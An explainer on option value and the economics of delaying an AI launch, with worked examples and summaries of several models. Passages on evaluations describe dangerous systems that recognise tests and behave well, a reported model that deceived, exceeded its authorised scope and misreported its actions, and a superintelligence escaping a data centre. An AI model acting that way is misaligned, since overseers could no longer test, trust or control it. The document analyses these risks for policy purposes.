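Economists use "option value" for several quantities, and according to the EA Forum page, people often use the term without defining it. Whether a number supports a delay can depend on which of these quantities it measures.

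#### The older option value

In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod described a premium that people might pay to keep something available when they aren't sure they will want it. Suppose there is an even chance that you will want to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth $40 to you. The expected value is $20. If you would pay $23 today to guarantee that the park stays open, the extra $3 is option value in this older sense.

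*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) traces this premium to risk aversion, which quasi-option value does not require. Quasi-option value is always zero or more, but the premium can be negative, as Bishop (1982) argued in *Option value*. Someone who would visit the park only in a good year, when they had money to spare, might pay less than $20 to keep it open, because the payment would hurt most in a bad year, when they wouldn't use the park.

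#### The value of information

The value of information is the value of the best available plan with learning minus the value of the best available plan without it. In the launch example, the best plan without learning is to launch now, which is worth 20. The value of information is therefore 72 − 20 = 52, slightly less than the quasi-option value of 54.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, measuring what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. It is never smaller than the ordinary value of information and can be much larger. For example, when the risk of catastrophe is 3%, launching now is the best plan whether or not waiting would bring an answer, so the value of information is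 zero, but the quasi-option value is 8.1.

Some of Hanemann's conclusions need modifying when the choice is among many levels of development rather than between full development and none. This matters for AI if developers can launch in small steps.

#### The value of an investment option

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied a similar problem for firms in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. As Pindyck had noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, most investments are hard to undo but can be postponed, so a firm can often wait for news about prices before it commits its money.

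In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. The option to postpone is therefore worth $773 − $600 = $173.

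*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates that the quasi-option value of the same wait is $227. Quasi-option value compares the $773 with the $545 a firm would expect to make if it waited a year and then built the factory without looking at the price, instead of with the $600.

Fisher argued that the two concepts were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they coincide only in special cases, and Fisher conceded. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the exact relation. Quasi-option value is what someone who waits gains from learning, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose between acting now and never acting. For the launch, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 72 − 20 = 52.

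In Traeger's version of the decision rule, a society should launch now only if the expected value of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to launch later without having learned anything. Here, the expected value of launching now is 20, while the other two values are 54 and 18, which add up to 72, so the society should wait.

The difference between the two concepts matters when a delay makes the launch safer as well as better understood. Suppose the wait also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Waiting without learning is then worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 270 = 54, and waiting with certain learning is worth 81. The quasi-option value is 81 − 54 = 27, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is 81 − 20 = 61, because it also includes the benefit of a safer launch.

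In that case, more than half the gain from waiting does not come from learning. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same distinction: delay can be better than acting now only if people will make a better-informed decision later or if the action itself will have become more beneficial. Supporters of an AI pause often hope for both, but they should not count safety progress as information.

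### Estimates from real decisions

Few economists have measured quasi-option value for real decisions. Fisher and Hanemann tried to do so for a perennial wild relative of corn discovered in a remote mountain range in Mexico. Farmers replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial crop bred from the wild plant might be cheaper to grow, but clearing the area could have wiped out the plant before anyone found it.

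They put the expected future benefits of developing the area at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. The quasi-option value came to $328 million, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. They based their figures for the corn market on published estimates but simply assumed a 25% chance that preservation would pay off at all, so the calculation illustrates the method better than it measures the plant's value.

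Other results vary a good deal. The OECD chapter describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. It also describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for giving up the chance to spend another year learning about the benefits, on average more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. This is weak evidence for such a large effect because the survey was small and the payments were hypothetical.

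### What happens when a condition fails

Waiting is the better choice in the launch example because the launch is irreversible, the wait is reversible, information arrives during the wait, and the decision-maker acts on it. If any of these four conditions fails completely, launching now becomes the better choice. Fisher points out that the option to postpone and the information gained by waiting have value only together.

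| What changes in the example | Launching now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 72 | Wait |
| A dangerous launch can be undone free of charge | 80 | 72 | Launch |
| The wait can never end | 20 | 0 | Launch |
| No information arrives | 20 | 18 | Launch |
| The society launches whatever it learns | 20 | 18 | Launch |

#### An irreversible launch

Suppose the society could launch now, find out just as quickly whether the technology was dangerous, and withdraw it before it did any harm. Launching would then be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is more than the 72 from waiting because a safe technology would bring its benefits sooner. Companies treat most ordinary products this way, since they can recall them if something goes wrong.

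*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* emphasises that reversibility is a matter of degree. If withdrawing a dangerous technology costs *c*, launching now is worth 80 − 0.2*c*, which beats waiting if *c* is below 40. At a cost of 300, launching now is worth only 20, the same as if it were irreversible. Whether to wait for more information about an AI system therefore depends partly on whether its developers could still shut it down after discovering it was dangerous.

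#### A reversible wait

If a pause turned into a permanent ban, the society would get 0 no matter how good the news was. A 50% chance of this would reduce the value of waiting from 72 to 36, which is still more than 20.

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter points out that warming continues while climate policy is delayed, and that this warming may be irreversible. People sometimes argue for postponing policy until the science improves, because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but a fair comparison has to include both kinds of loss.

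#### Information that could change the decision

Waiting is worth 18 if no information arrives, or if the information that arrives could not change what the society does. In the example, a launch is worthwhile at any risk of catastrophe below 25%. Suppose research can move the estimated risk only from 20% to either 16% or 24%, with equal odds. The society would launch in both cases, so the quasi-option value is zero.

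If the research could instead move the estimate to 10% or 30%, the society would launch after the good result and scrap the technology after the bad one. Waiting would then be worth half of 54, or 27, which is more than 20 even though the research never gives a certain answer. Graham-Tomasi proves more generally, for natural resources, that better information raises the value of holding back only if some possible findings would favor development and others would count against it.

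Fisher and Hanemann also assume that people can learn without developing. That is reasonable for wild plants, which botanists can study without clearing the land, but some dangers of an AI system may appear only once people are using it.

#### A decision-maker who acts on what it learns

A society gets no benefit from research if it would launch regardless of the findings. If the chance of learning the truth is *q*, and the society would heed bad news with probability *a*, waiting is worth 18 + 54*qa*.

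Because the two probabilities multiply, waiting can be worse than launching now even when neither probability is negligible. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear answer and a 10% chance that the government would cancel a launch if the answer was bad. Waiting is then worth 18 + 54 × 0.03, or about 19.6, so launching now is slightly better. If the research were the same but the government were certain to act, waiting would be worth 34.2.

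Waiting has option value only if a society would act on good news as well as bad. A society that would refuse to launch even after proof of safety gains nothing by waiting. A society may also lose the choice altogether if a rival launches first.

Before the research is finished, a government can make itself more likely to act on the results, for instance by passing a law that specifies which results would stop a launch and which would permit one. If such a law raised the chance of heeding bad news from 10% to 60%, the value of waiting in this example would rise from 19.6 to 27.7, enough to justify the delay without any improvement in the research. Munthe's idea of agreeing on exit conditions in advance could therefore help to make a delay worthwhile, in addition to helping end it.

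## When the prospect of learning does not justify waiting

Waiting was worth 72 in the launch example because the society was certain to learn by waiting whether the technology was dangerous. If only deployment can reveal the danger, the chance *q* of learning this by waiting is zero. Waiting is then worth 18 and launching now is worth 20, so a society that waits gives up benefits without learning anything.

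### Learning from time and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about a piece of land would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed it. A. M. Freeman objected in 1984 that people sometimes have to develop the land to get that information. In their reply, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) called learning that comes only from development "dependent" and all other learning "independent". They agreed with Freeman that dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

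Whether people can learn without starting development depends on what they are unsure about. An oil company can't tell whether the seabed off California holds enough oil to be worth extracting until it drills exploratory wells. But Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental disputes were about the damage from development or the value of what it would destroy, which scientists can usually study without going ahead with the development. Such research still takes money and effort, so it is justified only if the information is worth the cost.

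Laboratory tests can answer some questions about AI better than others. Researchers can test whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but they can hardly find out in a laboratory how ten years of using it would change schools or elections.

#### Small trials

Even if only use can teach, a society doesn't have to choose between launching everywhere and waiting. Suppose it launches a share *s* of the technology now, perhaps in one city, learns the truth from that, and launches the rest later only if the technology is safe. If nobody can undo the trial, and the harm is proportional to its size, this plan is worth

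20*s* + 72(1 − *s*) = 72 − 52*s*.

A trial covering 1% of the economy is worth about 71.5, almost as much as getting the answer without a trial. If the society can also withdraw a dangerous technology before it does harm, a trial covering a share *s* of the economy is worth 72 + 8*s*, so a bigger trial is slightly better because more people benefit early.

Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that information may instead increase with the amount of development, in which case the best trial could be fairly large. Some harms might not appear in a small trial. For example, testing an AI tutor in one school can't reveal what happens to the job market when every school adopts one.

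When the risk is extinction, the harm may not be proportional to the size of the trial. A superintelligence that could escape from one data centre might be as dangerous there as in a thousand. Suppose a dangerous system has a probability *e* of causing the full catastrophe during the trial, and otherwise reveals that it is dangerous. Ignoring any benefits from the trial itself, the plan is worth 72 − 60*e*. At *e* = 10% that is 66, so an informative trial can be much better than a launch even if it is rather dangerous.

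A trial is a bad choice when the system behaves well until it is able to cause a catastrophe. No trial of such a system is both small and informative, so it either ends in disaster or shows nothing. The trial is worth 18 − 6*e*, which is less than the value of waiting or launching now.

### When better science is a reason to do less now

Expecting to learn more can weaken the case for early precaution, even when the information comes with time. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that people enjoy using but that may later prove toxic, such as a fuel that pollutes the air. The damage depends on how much people use in the second of two periods, plus what remains in the environment from the first. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it between the periods, and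 ask which should use less of the product at the start.

Expecting better information can lead people to use either more or less now. The information will help them choose well later, so they can expect to be better off and have less need to hold back now. But they will also use a lot after good news and very little after bad news, which makes their future less certain. People who save more when the future is uncertain will want to use less now.

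The balance depends on two properties of *v*(*c*), the value people get from consuming an amount *c*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much someone dislikes a small gamble. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone save. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information justifies more prevention now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. That condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible levels of damage, or if *v* belongs to a family of functions economists often use. Otherwise, better information can justify either more or less prevention now.

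The condition is easiest to interpret when people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that they feel the same about gambling a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. For a coefficient γ other than 1, the value function is *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), and its derivatives are

*v*′ = *c*^(−γ), *v*″ = −γ*c*^(−γ−1), *v*‴ = γ(γ + 1)*c*^(−γ−2).

So *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*. *P* exceeds 2*A* only if γ + 1 > 2γ, which requires γ < 1.

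Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their consumption permanently. Anyone who would refuse that bet has a γ above 1 and fails the condition. Many people probably would refuse it, although Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In Martin and Pindyck's example with two catastrophes, γ was 2.

The prospect of learning can lead more risk-averse people to take less care early on, which seems odd. Suppose someone has 100 units of safe use to divide between now and later, and better knowledge will make each unit saved for later worth 1.5 units. Without that knowledge, they would use 50 now. With it, someone with low risk aversion (γ = 0.5) uses only 40 now, because saving has become more rewarding. Someone with higher risk aversion (γ = 2) uses 55, because their main worry is having too little later, and the new knowledge makes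 that less likely.

#### The irreversibility effect

Irreversibility adds a reason to hold back. If people can't remove a pollutant faster than it decays, they may learn that it is very toxic only when it is too late to reduce the amount already there. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) uses irreversibility and the prospect of better information to connect precaution with option value.

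The earlier article with Jullien includes a numerical example of both effects. The damage is equally likely to be high or low, and research can change the probability of high damage to 70% or 30%. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of this research lowers initial use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the pollution is irreversible. With γ = 1, research changes initial use only if the pollution is irreversible and the research is informative enough. With γ = 2, irreversibility works against the other effects, and better information can either raise or lower initial use.

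Gollier and Treich concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012) that the irreversibility effect supports precaution, but that the overall argument has a "weak economic basis" because other effects may work against it.

This is less of a problem for the launch example, where everyone is risk-neutral and no harm builds up before the launch, so only the irreversibility effect remains. It matters more for the accumulative risks that Vredenburgh describes, in which every new use of AI makes society a little more fragile. Someone who expects researchers to understand these risks much better in ten years could reasonably use more AI today, as long as people can still cut back at that point.

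### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

In three recent economic models, a society can adopt a technology gradually. The models' conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where information comes from.

#### Learning with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that information comes only with time. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as widespread disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

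In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the affected sectors are stuck with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies the formula to two versions of the new technology.

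| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, if the technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

So even a risk-neutral society should adopt very slowly at first and then speed up. After the first couple of decades, it should adopt a technology more slowly if that technology improves faster. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. This result holds only if the damage is larger than the output of the sectors concerned. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

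Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since they depend on an assumed wait of 20 years for a disaster. The more doubtful assumption is that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, but if hardly anyone uses a technology, a year without a disaster is weak evidence that it is safe.

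#### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) shows what changes if people learn by using the technology instead. His model has two periods, and if the technology is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

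Suppose full adoption is worth 100 per period if the technology is harmless and −300 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 30%, full adoption loses 20 on average in the first period, so a society that could learn nothing would never adopt. But suppose it can reverse the decision and will learn from one period of full adoption whether the technology is harmful. Continuing only if it is harmless adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, so in this example full adoption now is worth −20 + 63 = 43, and uncertainty about harm is a reason to adopt sooner.

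If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on how worried the society already is:

- At a 20% risk, it would adopt everywhere if it couldn't learn. When it can learn from use, the best start is about 69% of the economy, which leaves something to hold back if the news is bad.
- At a 26% risk, it would never adopt without learning. With learning, it should start with about 47%.
- At a 30% risk, it shouldn't adopt at all, because the information is no longer worth the harm it might take to get it.

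Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and the argument is strong for harms like these. Laboratory tests can find a technology's direct effects but often miss how people adapt to it. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by giving each one a personal tutor. Governments can also respond to such harms after they appear. The model fits extinction badly because it assumes that people will still be alive in the second period to act on bad news.

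Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the case for a pause rests on learning about the harms during it. If that is impossible, it recommends pushing forward "unless you are really worried". In the launch example, that exception applies when the risk of catastrophe is above 25%, because launching is then worse than never launching.

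#### Learning from both

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a developer that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The developer learns both from each increase in scale and from the passage of time, and some side effects may appear only after the technology has been used at a large scale for long enough. The developer is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it gains more from success or because it suffers less from harm.

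They show that a regulator can do well with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. For example, the regulator might let developers double the computing power they use for training each year, but freeze that amount if tests find serious deception. During a freeze, developers could keep using what they had already built.

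The regulator doesn't have to know everything the developer knows. If a risk-loving developer goes slower than the speed limit, it must have seen a reason to, and that reason should worry society at least as much. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across everything the developer might know or want. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This is an advantage over a pause of fixed length, which may end when the danger is as great as ever.

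The guarantee covers uncertainty about the developer but not mistakes by the regulator, who must work out the best path for society from the available information and then enforce it. The model also has only one developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

Some people consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence about the systems built since then. How strong it is as evidence about later systems depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to have caused serious harm by now. If that chance was 50%, the absence of serious harm lowers a 20% risk to 11%, but if it was only 10%, the risk falls just to 18%.

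### What people can learn about AI before a launch

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. Irving doesn't expect the basic disagreements behind that estimate to be settled before it is too late to change course, and wants a pause now.

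At a 50% risk, it is consistent to want a pause while expecting to learn little from it. With the payoffs in the launch example, launching would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100, so holding back is better whether or not anyone learns anything. Irving's case for stopping therefore doesn't depend on quasi-option value. Ending the pause is harder to justify, because someone would have to make the technology safer or find good evidence that the risk is below 25%, and if neither happens, the pause becomes a ban.

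#### Studying existing models

A pause on some experiments still lets researchers learn from others. As Gans quotes it, the 2023 letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time developing safety protocols that outside experts would audit. It explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general, so researchers could have gone on studying every existing model. A reader commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias made the common objection that "you can't learn while you're paused", because people learn about technology by running the experiment, but this assumes that a pause stops all experiments.

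Researchers can learn a lot from existing models about how training goes wrong and which safety methods work. These models are less helpful for judging a system with abilities that no existing model has. If a model is too weak to take control of anything, its failure to do so is weak evidence about how a stronger one would behave. A pause on training therefore allows plenty of learning, but perhaps not about the danger that worries its supporters most. To learn about that danger, they would need a pause after a more capable model is trained and before it is deployed.

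A worldwide pause would make it harder to learn what is lost by waiting. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that when a single region blocks a technology, others carry on and show what it is missing. If everyone pauses, no region is left for comparison.

#### Tests that a dangerous system can pass

Testing a finished system is the most direct way to learn about it before launch, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If a test catches a dangerous system with probability *d* and never fails a safe one, waiting for the result is worth 18 + 54*d*. If the test would catch 80% of dangerous systems, but half of those recognise it and behave well, *d* falls to 40% and the value of waiting falls from 61.2 to 39.6. That is still nearly twice the value of launching now, so a test can be well worth waiting for even if some dangerous systems pass by recognising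 it.

A pass lowers the risk from 20% to about 5% if no system recognises the test, but only to 13% if half of them do. If the catastrophe is valued at −300, the society should launch after a pass in both cases. If it is valued at −4,000, the risk must be below about 2.4% to justify launching, so a pass is enough only if the test catches more than 90% of dangerous systems. Researchers would struggle to show that a test is this good, because they have no known dangerous superintelligences to try it on.

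#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can change a company's decision. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did badly in alignment tests. It deceived more readily than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) specifies that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

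OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model, which is evidence that deployment is not the only way to learn. The decision also bears on whether developers will heed a warning, since at least one leading company has now given up a planned release because of one. In the earlier formula for the value of waiting, 18 + 54*qa*, the probability *a* of heeding a warning matters as much as the probability *q* of receiving one.

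This does not show that *a* is high in general. Shelving one model is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence, and a company might act differently if it expected a rival to launch first. The tests also caught a model that misbehaved while researchers were watching, which is little evidence that they would catch one that waited until no one was watching. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

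## The cost of delay to people now alive

While researchers test a system before launch, people die of diseases it might have cured. Those deaths hardly affect a calculation about a billion-year future, but the delay matters a great deal to someone who is ill today. In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom sets the long future aside and works out how long people now alive should want to wait, considering only their own lives.

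Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people die every day and most others now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, which concentrates in a few hours a danger that would otherwise build up day by day. The comparison is weak in one respect, because surgeons know from thousands of earlier operations how often a bypass kills and how much it helps, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

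### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If a launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *p* of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when

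(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure is based on averages, which makes it a limited guide to what risk is sensible. At a 90% risk, launching gives people an average of 140 more years, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets any. The result also depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%. Never launching is also a weak alternative to compare against, because a society could instead launch later, when it is safer.

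### The timing rule

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 (0.025) be the yearly death rate before a launch, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 (about 0.0007) the rate after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk *p* at a continuous rate *r*. If a tenth of the remaining risk disappears every year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Suppose the world is ready to launch and considers waiting a little longer. For each extra year of waiting, at the current rates:

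- the average person gains the year itself;
- the risk falls by *rp*, which adds *rp*/*m*₁ years of life expectancy, because a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years;
- each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and so missing an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

1 + *rp*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

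*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

So people should wait until the risk falls to this threshold and then launch. At 10% yearly safety progress, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. A risk that starts at *p*₀ takes ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years to fall to a threshold *p*\*.

| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
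| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The strangest entry is for a 50% risk and 1% progress, where the best plan is to launch at once despite an even chance that everyone dies. A year of safety work would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, which would add 7 years to life expectancy, or 8 counting the year itself. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and each would lose an even chance of 1,400 more years, an average loss of 17.5 years across the population. At 10% progress, the same year would remove five percentage points of risk and add 70 years to life expectancy, so waiting would be much better.

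The longest delays are justified when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 0.3%, but about 71% of people now alive would die first, and average life expectancy would be only about 430 years. For people who care only about their own lifespans, launching in 50 years is therefore worse than launching today at a 50% risk.

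If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who counts a billion years of later lives should wait 153 years. If they count only the lifespans of people now alive, they shouldn't wait at all, because 10% is already below the 18.6% threshold for waiting.

### Impatience, quality of life and caution

These figures give a year of life in the 3300s the same weight as one in the 2030s, and assume that a year after a launch is no better than a year before it. Bostrom changes both assumptions, then also assumes that people value each extra year less the more years they already expect. The table shows the results for 10% safety progress.

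| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

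#### Discounting

A discount rate ρ changes the launch threshold to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*), so people should wait for a lower risk. At 3%, 1,400 expected years of life are worth only about 33 years today, compared with about 18 for the ordinary 40. The life people could gain is then worth less than twice the life they stand to lose, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

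Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is high, which is true if safety improves at a decent pace. But at 1% safety progress and a 50% starting risk, a 3% discount rate changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The case for launching at such a high risk therefore depends on people discounting their own future years very little.

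#### Quality of life

A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait with a starting risk of 50% would still be about 3.6 years, because a larger gain also makes it more important to avoid failure.

If life is better after a launch, impatience can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. If life is equally good before and after a launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life is twice as good afterwards, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement.

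#### The diminishing value of extra years

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. To account for this, Bostrom applies constant relative risk aversion to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life instead of to consumption. He takes his risk-aversion parameter, γ = 0.26, from research on how people value length of life. This lengthens the waits somewhat, but in the 50% case the best plan still ends with a launch that has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

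Someone with a γ of 0.26 isn't very cautious. They would refuse the coin toss for twice as many years but accept it for about 2.6 times as many, and plenty of people would probably refuse even the second offer. The research also concerns ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence about how anyone would value centuries of life.

### The old, the young and the badly off

A delay affects people differently depending on how long they expect to live, which an average doesn't show. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch when the risk falls to 48%. Someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait until it falls to 13%. From a starting risk of 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second nearly thirteen years.

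People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom therefore thinks prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worse off, should generally want an earlier launch than his averages suggest. Poor countries are not an exception. Their populations are younger, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

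The argument depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is a misfortune to die before about seventy, but living far beyond that adds little. If so, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, the old have little to gain from a successful one, and the best launch date is much later. He thinks this view rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

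That is good evidence that very old people value their lives more than others suppose, but it hardly helps us judge whether a thousandth year would be worth as much as a fortieth. Someone can reject seventy as a cut-off and still think that children have a stronger claim to an ordinary lifespan than anyone has to one several times as long.

Concern for family doesn't clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

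### A short pause at the end

Safety has so far improved at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest once AGI exists and researchers can use it to help. His two-phase model separates the time before AGI becomes available from any deliberate pause between then and deployment.

In one version, AGI is available today, and the model uses the 3% discount rate and the cautious valuation of extra years. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months, 10% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

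Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, so the answers of "months" or "a few years" come largely from Bostrom's guesses about how long the productive stages last. He gives reasons for these guesses but no measurements. If researchers kept making rapid progress for ten years, a much longer pause could be best.

When people can also speed up the first phase, the best plan in the model can be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting AGI quickly and then pausing before launch. Suppose AGI would normally take another five years, with safety improving by 5% a year in the meantime. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been available.

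This is a reasonable argument for saving a pause until it will do the most good, but a weaker one for hurrying beforehand. Hurrying gives up the safety work of the first phase, which over five years would have lowered a 20% risk to about 15% before AGI arrived. The model includes that loss, but it assumes that haste doesn't make the system more dangerous in any other way and that people will actually pause once AGI arrives. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of the first phase much.

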